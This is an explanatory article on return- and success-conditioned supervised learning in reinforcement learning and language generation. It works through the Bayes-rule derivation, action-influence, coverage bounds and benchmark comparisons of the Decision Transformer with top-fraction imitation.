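# Return- and reward-conditioned generation, and the limits of asking for higher scores

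## What it means to condition on a score

In score-conditioned generation, developers train a model on outputs of mixed quality, each labeled with the score it received. The model learns to predict an output from the prompt and score together, and developers then request good outputs by specifying a high score. A score here is any number that rates a whole output, such as a reader's mark for an answer or the points total at the end of a video game. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose sequences of actions to collect reward, call the method return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) and have produced most of the theory. Language model developers use the same idea when they specify the desired quality in a prompt or with a special control token.

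Conditioning on a score is appealing because it makes use of mediocre data. Plain imitation of a mixed dataset reproduces the mixture, and imitating only the best examples discards most of the data. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) observes that a run with a middling total reward is a poor demonstration of how to earn a high total but a perfect demonstration of how to earn that middling one. Every run is therefore correct training data for a request for the score it earned. Whether the trained model can also be relied on when asked for a high score, or for one higher than any in the data, depends on what exactly it learns.

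### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode. The return-to-go at step $t$ is the part of that sum still to come:

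$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T .$$

The behaviour policy, written $\beta$, is the process that produced the training trajectories. It may be a person, an earlier model or a mixture of many of them. Different members of a mixture act differently in the same situation, so the current situation alone may not determine what happens next. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) points out that the state must then include the full history so far.

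The labels come from hindsight: once an episode is over, its return is a known fact, and every action in the episode can carry it. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the training loss as

$$\hat L(\pi) = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal D}\ \sum_{t} \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\, g(\tau)\big),$$

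where $\mathcal D$ is the set of trajectories and $g(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$. Minimising this loss means giving high probability to the action that the behaviour policy took, given the state it was in and the return that followed. Nothing in the expression favours high returns. A trajectory that earned 3 and one that earned 300 count equally, step for step, and the preference for 300 enters only when somebody types it in.

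The number typed in is the target score. Many implementations use the return-to-go as the label instead of the whole return, which is equivalent as long as the state includes the rewards already received. With the return-to-go, each reward must be subtracted from the target as the episode goes on. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal result as one network containing a family of policies, one for each target.

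### One episode

*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-state environment small enough to work through by hand. From $s_0$, action $a_1$ earns 2 points and leads to $s_1$, while action $a_2$ earns 1 point and ends the episode. From $s_1$, the only action is $a_3$, which loses 1 point and ends the episode. A request in this system specifies a return and the number of steps in which to collect it.

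Suppose we ask for a return of 1 in two steps from $s_0$. The only two-step segment in the data that starts at $s_0$ and has a return of 1 begins with $a_1$, so the agent takes $a_1$ and earns 2. The algorithm subtracts this reward from the target return and one from the number of steps, which leaves a request for −1 in one step. At $s_1$, only $a_3$ matches that request in the data, so the agent takes it, receives −1, and finishes with the requested return of 1.

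The target is negative after a good first move because the request was for a total of 1 and the running total is already 2, so reaching 1 requires losing a point. The step count also matters, since a request for 1 point in a single step selects $a_2$. If the request asked only for a total of 1 by the end of the episode, without a number of steps, both actions would fit, and the model would divide its probability between $a_1$ and $a_2$ according to how often each occurs in the data among episodes with that total. A request for 2 by the end of the episode cannot be met, because no complete episode from $s_0$ earns more than 1.

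### The formula

For larger problems it helps to know what the model converges to. Assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them perfectly. Minimising the loss then recovers $P_\beta(a \mid s, g)$, the probability that the behaviour policy took action $a$ in state $s$, counting only the cases where the return turned out to be $g$. The joint probability of an action and a return factors in two ways:

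$$\beta(a \mid s)\,P_\beta(g \mid s, a) \;=\; P_\beta(a, g \mid s) \;=\; P_\beta(g \mid s)\,P_\beta(a \mid s, g).$$

Dividing by $P_\beta(g \mid s)$ gives Bayes' rule in the form on which Brandfonbrener and colleagues build their analysis:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) \;=\; \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)} .$$

The conditioned policy is the behaviour policy with each action's probability multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is the chance of ending with the target score after taking that action, divided by the overall chance of ending with it from the current state. If an action makes the target score twice as likely as usual, conditioning doubles that action's probability. If every action leads to the target score equally often, all the ratios equal 1 and conditioning doesn't change the policy.

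An action that the behaviour policy never takes has $\beta(a \mid s) = 0$, so its conditioned probability is also zero, whatever the ratio. The ratio depends on how often an action leads to exactly $g$, not on its average return, so an action that always leads to a 9 gets probability zero when the target is 8. The numerator is the chance of reaching $g$ by taking $a$ now and then following the behaviour policy, which can differ from the chance of reaching $g$ under the best possible continuation.

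The denominator $P_\beta(g \mid s)$, called the coverage of the target, is the probability that the behaviour policy produces the score $g$ from the starting point $s$. When coverage is low, the formula still holds but has to be estimated from few examples, and the guarantees that Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove all require coverage above some positive minimum. When coverage is zero, the formula is undefined. Russo rules out that case by assuming that success is possible from every state, however improbable.

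The same derivation also works if the event is a score of "at least $g$", or plain success or failure, instead of an exact score. Russo studies success or failure, and defines the success-conditioned policy as the distribution of actions in each state among trajectories that ended in success. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, suggested training a model on requests for "more than" a given reward. The trainer labels a stretch of behaviour with half, three quarters or seven eighths of the reward it earned, and switches on an extra input that marks the number as a lower bound. Many more trajectories satisfy a lower bound than an exact figure, so each request uses more of the data.

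### A thousand answers

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 answers to one kind of question, each scored from 1 to 10, with none scoring above 8. Of the 200 answers that show their working step by step, 10% scored 8, compared with 1% of the other 800.

| Kind of answer | Number | Share of all answers | Number with an 8 | Share of the 8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its steps | 200 | 20% | 20 | 71% |
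| Does not | 800 | 80% | 8 | 29% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 28 | 100% |

Treat the choice between the two kinds as a single action. The chance of an 8 is 0.10 for a stepwise answer and 0.028 overall, so the ratio is about 3.6, and a request for an 8 raises the share of stepwise answers from 20% to

$$0.20 \times \frac{0.10}{0.028} \approx 0.71 .$$

Counting gives the same result, because 20 of the 28 answers that scored 8 show their steps. Srivastava and colleagues define their estimate the same way, as the fraction of matching cases that began with the action in question.

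The shift is large, but 29% of the answers to a request for an 8 would still skip the steps. Stepwise answers are ten times as likely to earn an 8, but answers that skip the steps are four times as common, so the odds of getting a stepwise answer rise from 1:4 to 10:4. A method that always picked the better kind would show the steps every time. The calculation uses only how often stepwise answers and 8s occur together, so it doesn't depend on why stepwise answers do better. Readers may like to see the working, or the people who show their working may also know more.

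If we ask for a 10 instead, the numerator is $0.20 \times 0$ and the denominator is 0, because no answer of either kind received that score. The result, 0/0, is undefined, which is different from stepwise answers having probability zero or the shares staying at 20% and 80%. A neural network will still write something when asked for a 10, but the training objective does not constrain what it writes, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) observes of targets far above the data.

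### Language generation as a sequence of actions

The example of the thousand answers treated the kind of answer as one choice, but a language model makes many choices, because it writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the standard translation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the next state is always the old text with the new token added to the end. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives every token a reward of 0 except the end-of-sequence token, which earns the score of the completed answer. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same scheme but also ends an answer when it reaches a maximum length.

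When a prompt requests a score, no reward arrives before the end of the answer, so the return-to-go equals the final score throughout and the target never needs adjusting. A request for an 8 at the top of the prompt remains the correct label for every token after it. Any collection of text by many writers is a mixture of behaviour policies, and the state meets the condition for learning from such a mixture because the text so far is the complete history of the episode.

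The deterministic transitions matter more. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying together the conditioned probabilities of each token gives the probability of the whole answer given the score:

$$\prod_t P_\beta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, g) = P_\beta(y \mid x, g),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. A model that had learned these probabilities exactly would, when asked for an 8, write answers distributed like those that received an 8. They need not earn the mark a second time, since an inconsistent reader may have been generous the first time.

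A weaker model falls well short of this. Suppose it has learned only that high-scoring answers tend to show their steps, so it shows the steps in 71% of its answers and otherwise writes as before. By the rates in the table, about 7.4% of its answers would then earn an 8 ($0.714 \times 0.10 + 0.286 \times 0.01$). That is more than the original 2.8%, but its answers still lack whatever else made those 28 answers good, which depends on the choice of every later word.

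When an environment's transitions are random, high-scoring trajectories reflect both good actions and lucky events, and even with an exact model, a policy can repeat only the actions. Russo notes that the states visited in the behaviour policy's successful trajectories can therefore differ from those visited by the success-conditioned policy, but that they coincide when the environment is deterministic, as in language generation.

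### Where the method came from

The idea appeared in several papers in December 2019. Schmidhuber, whose drafts go back to 2017, proposed "Upside-Down RL", which takes the desired reward and the time allowed as inputs and learns to output actions, whereas the usual approach learns to predict reward from actions. Srivastava and colleagues supplied the working algorithm and the experiments. Kumar, Peng and Levine independently developed a closely related method and tried two kinds of label, the return-to-go and the advantage. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state, and they found it more effective. They also fed the target into every layer of the network by multiplication, to keep the network from ignoring it. They reported that a significant gap remained between their results and the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

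These early systems collected new data during training by acting on their own requests and adding the results to the training set. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea offline, using data fixed in advance. They wrote each trajectory as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action, and trained a GPT-style transformer to predict the actions. The desired return then works much like a prompt. On nine datasets from simulated walking robots, their model averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Conservative Q-learning, a leading method that estimates the value of each action, averaged 63.9. The results on Atari games were less even. In Qbert, the Decision Transformer scored 15.4 and conservative Q-learning scored 104.2, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's performance.

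Much of the interest in that paper was in the transformer, which *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) removed. A plain two-layer feedforward network, given the state and the desired outcome together, was competitive with more complicated methods in every group of tasks tested, though weaker where the data came from random behaviour. Capacity and regularisation needed careful tuning, which makes sense for a network that has to represent both good and bad behaviour and distinguish them by a single input. Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) named this family of methods "return-conditioned supervised learning" and gave it its first systematic theory.

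### Goals and reward definitions

Emmons and colleagues generalize the label from the return to any outcome of the trajectory. The most common alternative to the return is a state that the agent later reached. For example, if a robot wandered to the north-east corner of a maze, its trajectory is an example of how to get there. Training on such labels gives a goal-conditioned policy, and the Bayes formula applies with the goal in place of the score.

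A return specifies only how much the result should be worth, whereas a goal describes the result itself. A model conditioned on a return must therefore learn from the data what kind of behaviour is worth that much. In the maze tasks, Emmons and colleagues gave their network the location of the goal. They acknowledge that this assumes knowledge of how the reward is defined, while a return-conditioned method needs only samples of the reward. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also note that earlier theoretical guarantees for goal-conditioned learning do not transfer to returns.

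*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) has a confusingly similar name, but it conditions on the definition of the reward rather than a target score. In many control problems, the reward combines several measurable components, such as forward speed and energy use. The agent receives a description of how these components are weighted as input. During training, the algorithm recomputes the rewards in stored experience under altered weightings (in one version, it multiplies each weight by something between 0.25 and 4) and trains the agent to do well under each of them. The main aim is to improve performance on the original weighting, and the method did so by around 10% on 23 simulated control tasks.

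A return-conditioned policy for a walking robot might receive the number 300, meaning a total of 300 points. The agent of Nauman and colleagues might instead receive the pair (1, 0.5), meaning that speed counts fully and energy use counts half. It is trained, with the help of a learned estimate of future reward, to get the highest total it can under that weighting. Doubling the weight on speed changes what counts as good behaviour, whereas raising a target from 300 to 600 leaves the scoring unchanged and asks for trajectories that score twice as high, which the data may not contain.

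## Asking for a high score that the data contain

In the example of the thousand answers, a request for an 8 has a definite meaning because 28 answers received that mark, so the denominator of the Bayes formula is positive. We can't determine from the formula alone how much better the resulting policy is than the one that produced the data. The formula also uses exact probabilities, whereas a trained model has to estimate them from however many 8s were in its training data.

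### The gain from conditioning

Russo works out the gain for outcomes that are either a success or a failure. Success can be any event that the data record, such as an 8 from the reader or a correct final answer. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability that the behaviour policy ends in success after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be its overall probability of success from $s$. The advantage of the action is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and Bayes' rule gives the success-conditioned policy as

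$$\pi_+(a \mid s) \;=\; \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} \;=\; \beta(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right).$$

His smallest example is a two-armed bandit, a problem with a single choice between two levers and nothing afterwards. Lever 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and lever 2 with probability 0.505. The behaviour policy pulls each lever half the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts. Of those successes, 49.5% came from lever 1 and 50.5% from lever 2, so the conditioned policy pulls the levers in those proportions. Its success rate is

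$$0.495 \times 0.495 + 0.505 \times 0.505 = 0.50005 .$$

Pulling lever 2 every time would succeed with probability 0.505. The available gain is 0.005, and conditioning achieves 0.00005, or 1% of it. More data would not help, because this calculation already uses the exact probabilities. Anyone who estimated the two success rates from the same data would pull lever 2 every time.

Yet the same formula raised the chance of an 8 from 2.8% to 7.4% when the choice was between showing the steps and not showing them. The difference lies in how much the choice affects the outcome. Russo measures this with what he calls action-influence, which is the variance of the success probability across the behaviour policy's own actions, divided by the square of the average success probability:

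$$\mathcal I(s) \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \beta}\,[\,Q(s,a)\,]}{V(s)^2} .$$

Action-influence is zero if the policy always does the same thing, or if every action it takes succeeds equally often. For the levers it is $(0.005/0.5)^2 = 0.0001$. For the two kinds of answer, the success probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01 have a mean of 0.028 and a standard deviation of 0.036, so the action-influence is $(0.036/0.028)^2 \approx 1.65$. When there is only one choice, conditioning multiplies the success rate by $1 + \mathcal I$.

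| Choice | Success rate before | Action-influence | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levers (0.495 and 0.505) | 50% | 0.0001 | 50.005% |
| Showing the steps or not | 2.8% | 1.65 | 7.4% |
| The complete answer, with consistent marking | 2.8% | 34.7 | 100% |

The last row treats the complete answer as one action and assumes a reader who always gives the same text the same mark. Each answer then has a success probability of either 0 or 1, and exact conditioning on an 8 leaves only answers that receive an 8. The same procedure can therefore barely improve the chance of success or guarantee it, depending on whether the choices it can adjust determine the outcome.

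### Improvement, policy change and action-influence

With many states and steps, the simple multiplication no longer gives the whole gain, but Russo proves that an equality still holds at every state:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)}{V(s)}}_{\text{relative improvement}} \;=\; \underbrace{\chi^2\big(\pi_+ \,\|\, \beta\big)}_{\text{policy change}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathcal I(s)}_{\text{action-influence}} .$$

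The middle term is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It takes the proportional change in each action's probability, squares it, and averages the squares over the behaviour policy:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2 .$$

By the formula for $\pi_+$, the proportional change in an action's probability is $A/V$, so the policy change is the average of $(A/V)^2$. Because advantages average to zero under the behaviour policy, this average equals the variance of $Q$ divided by $V^2$, which is the action-influence. To find the improvement, we replace $\pi_+$ with $\beta(1 + A/V)$ in the sum on the left. The $\beta A$ terms sum to zero, leaving the sum of $\beta A^2/V$. Dividing this by $V$ gives the average of $(A/V)^2$ again.

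"Relative improvement" means the gain from taking one conditioned action and then returning to the old behaviour. Russo also shows that conditioning at every step does at least as well, so the new success probability from any state is at least $V(s)\,(1 + \mathcal I(s))$. Asking for success therefore never lowers the chance of success if the model has learned the conditional probabilities exactly. When exact conditioning helps little, it is because the policy barely changes, as in the bandit.

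The guarantee covers only the requested event. A request for exactly 8 raises the chance of an 8, but it need not raise the average score, and in a game of chance a request for a very high score can lower the average. Russo describes a way of labelling outputs that extends the guarantee to the average score. He rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each output a success with a probability equal to its score, so an output with a score of 0.8 counts as a success four times as often as one with 0.2. The expected rescaled score then equals the success rate, so every result above applies to it.

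### Success conditioning as constrained optimisation

Some widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, among them Trust Region Policy Optimization, improve a policy in small steps. They maximise an estimate of the new policy's performance while limiting how far it may move from the old one, because the estimate is reliable only nearby. The permitted neighbourhood is the trust region. Success conditioning involves no explicit optimisation of this kind, but Russo proves that its result is the exact solution of such a problem:

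$$\max_\pi \ \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi \,\|\, \beta\big) \ \le\ \sum_s d^+(s)\,\mathcal I(s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the expected number of times the behaviour policy visits state $s$ in an episode, and $d^+(s)$ is the same number among successful episodes only. The objective increases when the new policy chooses better actions in the states that the behaviour policy visited, but it does not account for the new policy reaching different states.

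The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average product of two quantities is at most the square root of the product of their average squares. Let $c = \pi/\beta - 1$ be the proportional change that a candidate policy makes. Successful episodes visit a state in proportion to $d(s)\,V(s)$. Weighting states this way makes the objective, up to a constant factor, the average of $c$ times $A/V$, and the constraint requires the average of $c^2$ to be at most the average of $(A/V)^2$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average of $c$ times $A/V$ is then also at most the average of $(A/V)^2$. The success-conditioned policy reaches this bound because it sets $c$ equal to $A/V$ everywhere.

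The right-hand side of the constraint equals the distance that conditioning moves the policy, so the theorem gives no independent reason to stop there. In the bandit, a larger move would have been far better. The theorem is more informative about which changes the constraint restricts most. Dropping an action the behaviour policy often took adds little to the chi-squared divergence, but giving substantial probability to one it hardly ever took adds a great deal. Suppose the behaviour policy takes some action once in 10,000 times. A chi-squared limit of 1 lets a new policy take it about 1% of the time. The same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old, which mirror-descent policy optimisation uses, would allow about 16%.

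The formula for $\pi_+$ also implies that conditioning can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/V(s)$, because $Q$ is at most 1. If half of all attempts succeed, an action can become at most twice as likely, and if 2.8% succeed, up to 36 times as likely. Conditioning on a rarer target can therefore change the policy more, but leaves fewer examples to learn the change from.

The equality also suggests that developers can check for a possible gain by measuring the chi-squared divergence between the original and the conditioned model on successful outputs held back from training, without generating or scoring new outputs. If the divergence is close to zero, exact conditioning can offer almost no gain. The check requires both models' full probabilities for the next action at each step, because using only the action taken in a successful output gives a biased estimate. A large divergence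 is harder to interpret, since poor fitting can also cause one. Russo leaves open how useful the measure will be in large-scale training.

### Imperfect models and deterministic generation

A trained model only approximates the success-conditioned policy, and a small error in training can have a larger effect in use. Developers measure the loss on the states that successful training trajectories passed through, but the model acts in the states that it reaches itself. In a stochastic environment these states can differ, because the model cannot reproduce the luck that helped successful trajectories avoid difficult states. When the model reaches those states, it has few successful examples to draw on from training.

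Russo bounds the damage in his Proposition 6.1. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the model's loss on successful trajectories exceeds the lowest possible loss. Let $M$ be the largest factor by which the exact success-conditioned policy visits any state more often than the successful trajectories did. (His main text has this ratio the other way up, but the proof uses it in this form.) If $\rho$ denotes a policy's success rate and $\hat\pi$ the trained model, then

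$$\big|\,\rho(\hat\pi) - \rho(\pi_+)\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{M\Delta/2}\,.$$

When transitions are deterministic, $M$ is 1. By definition, the success-conditioned policy chooses actions in each state with the same frequencies as the successful trajectories. Because the current state and action determine the next state, the policy also visits states with the same frequencies as those trajectories at every step. Text generation has deterministic transitions, so a loss measured on successful answers also applies when the model is used, with no penalty for a shift in the distribution of states.

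The bound can still be weak for long texts, because $\Delta$ is the sum of the excess loss over all the tokens of an answer. Suppose the excess is 0.0002 nats per token. For answers of 100 tokens, $\Delta$ is 0.02, and the model's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the exact one. For answers of 1,000 tokens, $\Delta$ is 0.2, and the margin grows to 32 points.

### How rare the target can be

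Brandfonbrener and colleagues study how far the achieved return can fall short of the target. Their Theorem 1 still assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, so the shortfall it describes comes from the method and not from poor training. Episodes last $H$ steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.

The theorem makes three assumptions. One is coverage: from every starting state, the behaviour policy must produce exactly the target return with probability at least $\alpha$. Another is near determinism, which means that an action leads to its usual reward and next state except with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The starting state may vary freely. The remaining assumption, consistency, requires the target to fall by each reward as the agent receives it, as in the four-state example earlier, and an implementation can always enforce this. If $g$ is the target and $J$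 is the average return of the conditioned policy, then

$$\mathbb E[g] - J \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2 .$$

An environment that departs from its usual course once in 1,000 steps has $\varepsilon = 0.001$. With 10-step episodes, if one episode in ten reaches the target, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the shortfall is at most $0.001 \times 12 \times 100 = 1.2$ points out of a possible 10. If only one episode in a hundred reaches it, the bound rises to $0.001 \times 102 \times 100 = 10.2$ points, which exceeds the largest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

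The $1/\alpha$ arises because rare departures can account for a large share of rare scores. If each of ten steps has a one in 1,000 chance of a departure, about 1% of episodes contain one. When 10% of episodes reach the target, departures can explain at most about a tenth of those successes, and the rest come from actions that reliably lead to the target. When only 1% of episodes reach it, departures could explain nearly all of them, and imitating the actions in those episodes may not reproduce the score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples in which the shortfall matches the bound up to a constant factor.

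This does not contradict Russo's guarantee. Even when the bound is useless, exact conditioning makes the chance of reaching the target at least as high as under the behaviour policy. But a rise from 1% to 2% is still far from the reliable result that someone requesting the score might expect.

If the environment is deterministic, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the shortfall vanishes for any positive $\alpha$. If the target is also the best achievable return from each starting state, the conditioned policy is optimal. Rawat (2026) restates this condition, saying that a return-conditioned policy recovers the optimal one only when the environment is close to deterministic or the target matches what an optimal policy would earn. For text, the only remaining source of randomness is the scoring. A reader who gives an unusual mark to one answer in ten makes the final step random with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.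 The factor $H^2$ is then pessimistic, because it allows for a departure at every token.

### How much data a rare target needs

In a deterministic environment a rare target is no obstacle to the ideal conditioned policy, but it remains an obstacle to learning that policy. Theorem 2 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues compares the ideal policy $\pi_g$ with a trained one, $\hat\pi_g$:

$$J(\pi_g) - J(\hat\pi_g) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\,\sqrt{2L} .$$

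$L$ is the model's excess loss averaged over the whole dataset. $C$ bounds how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the behaviour policy did. Coverage must now hold in every state, not only at the start, so $\alpha$ is the lowest probability, across states, that the behaviour policy earns the rest of the target.

The bound divides by $\alpha$ because the training loss is an average over all examples. If only one example in a hundred carries the target score, the model can handle that label badly and still have a low loss. With $C = 1$ and $H = 10$, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most one point requires a loss below $5 \times 10^{-7}$ when $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the target is ten times rarer, with $\alpha$ at 0.01, the loss must be a hundred times lower, below $5 \times 10^{-9}$.

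The requirement looks even worse in terms of the number of trajectories, because the guarantee improves only with the fourth root of that number. A tenfold drop in $\alpha$ therefore takes 10,000 times as much data to offset. That much data is sufficient, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not know whether the fourth root is necessary. The theorem also allows for little generalisation between neighbouring scores. They point out that a small, well-structured class of policies could use low-return trajectories to learn about high-return ones.

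They also construct a deterministic example in which no such improvement to the analysis would help. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. In the good branch, one action earns 1 point each time, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. In the poor branch, the corresponding action earns half a point, and the behaviour policy takes it 50% of the time. In either branch, the agent earns no more points once it takes the other action.

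To collect $k$ points in the good branch, the behaviour policy has to take the earning action $k$ times in a row, which has probability on the order of $0.1^k$. The poor branch needs $2k$ such steps, but each is far more likely, so the probability is on the order of $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. In an episode of 20 steps, a trajectory with 5 points is therefore roughly a hundred times more likely to come from the poor branch, and an agent asked for 5 points goes there almost every time.

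The poor branch can never yield more than about $H/2$ points. The agent chooses the good branch only when asked for more than that, and the behaviour policy earns such a return with probability below $10^{-H/2}$. With 20 steps, seeing one such return takes on the order of ten billion trajectories. The best score in a million trajectories would typically be around 9, earned in the poor branch. The agent can deliver a 9 on request, but close to 20 was possible. A method that estimates the value of each action from individual steps would need to see each of the few actions only a handful of times to find the better branch.

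### Experiments with rare and common targets

In 2022, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether the same difficulty arises with neural networks. They simulated a point moving in a plane with a goal region in the centre, and recorded 100 trajectories of 400 steps each. The behaviour policy was a random walk that tended towards the top right. They scored this behaviour with three reward functions, which changed how often high returns occurred without changing how the point moved.

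| Reward function | Points per step | Result for return-conditioned methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of fire | 1 in the goal, −1 in a ring around it, 0 elsewhere | No positive returns |
| Sparse | 1 in the goal, 0 elsewhere | Difficulty, though less severe |
| Dense | 1 in the goal, falling gradually with distance | Good returns |

The ring covers more area than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal had usually lost more points in the ring than it gained inside. Few trajectories, if any, had a positive return. Both return-conditioned methods in the test, the Decision Transformer and the simpler feedforward network of Emmons and colleagues, failed under this reward function. Both did well under the dense reward, where even the score of a walk that missed the goal reflected how close it had come. Implicit Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions, did even better there. TD3+BC,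 which combines value estimates with imitation, was sometimes unstable in training.

The same researchers also tested these methods on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets for simulated robots, all with deterministic transitions. Methods based on value estimates did better on most of the datasets, most clearly in mazes where a four-legged robot must reach a goal. The Decision Transformer did better on a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, but the value-based methods recovered when given 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task. Conditioning thus worked better when the dataset was small but had good returns, and value estimation worked better when the data were broad but trajectories rarely succeeded. The researchers used three random seeds per method, so the closer comparisons are uncertain.

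Emmons and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking for the mazes, where their supervised method beat every value-based method they tried. But they gave their network the location of the goal instead of a return, so even a walk that missed the goal was useful training data. A return of 0 shows only that the walk failed. Together, the two results suggest that coverage depends as much on the choice of label as on the behaviour in the data.

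### Conditioning or keeping only the best

A simple alternative to conditioning on a high score is top-fraction imitation, which keeps only the best-scoring examples and imitates them. In the ideal case, the two methods can produce the same result. If we keep only the 28 answers that scored 8 and imitate them perfectly, we get the distribution of answers given a score of 8, which is also what we would get by training on all 1,000 answers and requesting an 8. The conditioned model can also answer requests for other scores, but any other difference must come from finite data and imperfect models.

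Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive nearly the same theoretical guarantees for conditioning and top-fraction imitation. For top-fraction imitation, coverage is the chance of a score at or above the cutoff, and the dataset size counts only the examples that meet the cutoff. Conditioning keeps all the examples, which helps if low-scoring ones still show something useful about how to act. For example, an answer that scored 3 may have sound grammar and a correct opening that a network can learn from. But conditioning requires learning a harder function. Emmons and colleagues found that their best networks were generally larger than those typically used for ordinary imitation or for reinforcement learning with fresh data.

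Conditioning on return has a clear benefit over imitating all the data when the data vary in quality. Chen and colleagues trained the same network on Atari games with and without the return as an input. Adding the return raised the score from 138.9 to 267.5 in Breakout and from 85.2 to 106.1 in Pong, but made little difference in Qbert or Seaquest. Among the D4RL walking tasks, the largest proportional difference was on a dataset of everything a HalfCheetah agent did while learning, where plain imitation scored 4.3 and the Decision Transformer scored 36.6. When the HalfCheetah data came from a single moderately good policy, imitation scored 43.1 and the Decision Transformer scored 42.6.

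The advantage largely disappears when the comparison is with imitation of only the highest-scoring data. Chen and colleagues trained imitation models on the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the D4RL data, and in most environments the Decision Transformer was only competitive with the best of these models. They took this as a sign that it can focus on one part of the data after training on all of it. In most of the Atari games, where they used 1% of the available recordings, it did better than the models trained on filtered data, as one would expect if low-scoring examples matter more when data are scarce.

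Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, sorted the trajectories in D4RL by return and trained each method on the best few percent, then on progressively larger shares. Conservative Q-learning reached its highest score with about 5% of the data and sometimes got worse as lower-return trajectories were added. The Decision Transformer needed about 20% but never got worse with more. Plain imitation, which is equivalent to top-fraction imitation on these subsets, did best with the top 20% to 40% and then declined sharply. The return label evidently protects a model from the harm that poor examples do to an imitator, but this experiment gives little sign that the poorest examples improve the model.

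These researchers also moved all the reward in each D4RL trajectory to its final step. Conservative Q-learning's average score fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer's fell only from 77.5 to 76.6. They compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning and with imitation of the full dataset, and recommended it for such sparse rewards.

Top-fraction imitation was missing from that headline comparison, and Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, added it. They followed the same experimental design, kept the best 10% of trajectories in each D4RL dataset, and imitated them with a small feedforward network. To separate the effect of the filter from that of the network, they also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered data. Their averages for three kinds of dataset, on a scale where 100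 is expert performance, were:

| Source of the data | Imitation of all data | Decision Transformer, all data | Top 10%, feedforward network | Top 10%, Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One medium-quality policy | 53.9 | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| An agent's whole training up to medium quality | 14.6 | 58.8 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| Medium-quality and expert policies | 47.7 | 104.3 | 104.6 | 98.0 |
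| Average | 38.7 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 |

The filtered feedforward network beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine datasets. Its higher average comes from the data recorded while agents were training, where most trajectories are poor. On the medium-quality data it scored slightly lower. Its average lead was less than three points, while the standard deviation between random seeds was typically about six. On two robot-arm tasks that gave a reward only for success, the filtered network succeeded in 89% of attempts and the Decision Transformer in 86%. The Decision Transformer took about three times as long to train and had about twice as many parameters.

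Omori and colleagues attribute the near tie to how little information a sparse reward contains. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it only separates good trajectories from bad ones, and a filter uses the same information. They conclude that the Decision Transformer is not preferable for sparse rewards and, based on earlier work by others, doubt that it is preferable for dense rewards in robotic tasks of this type.

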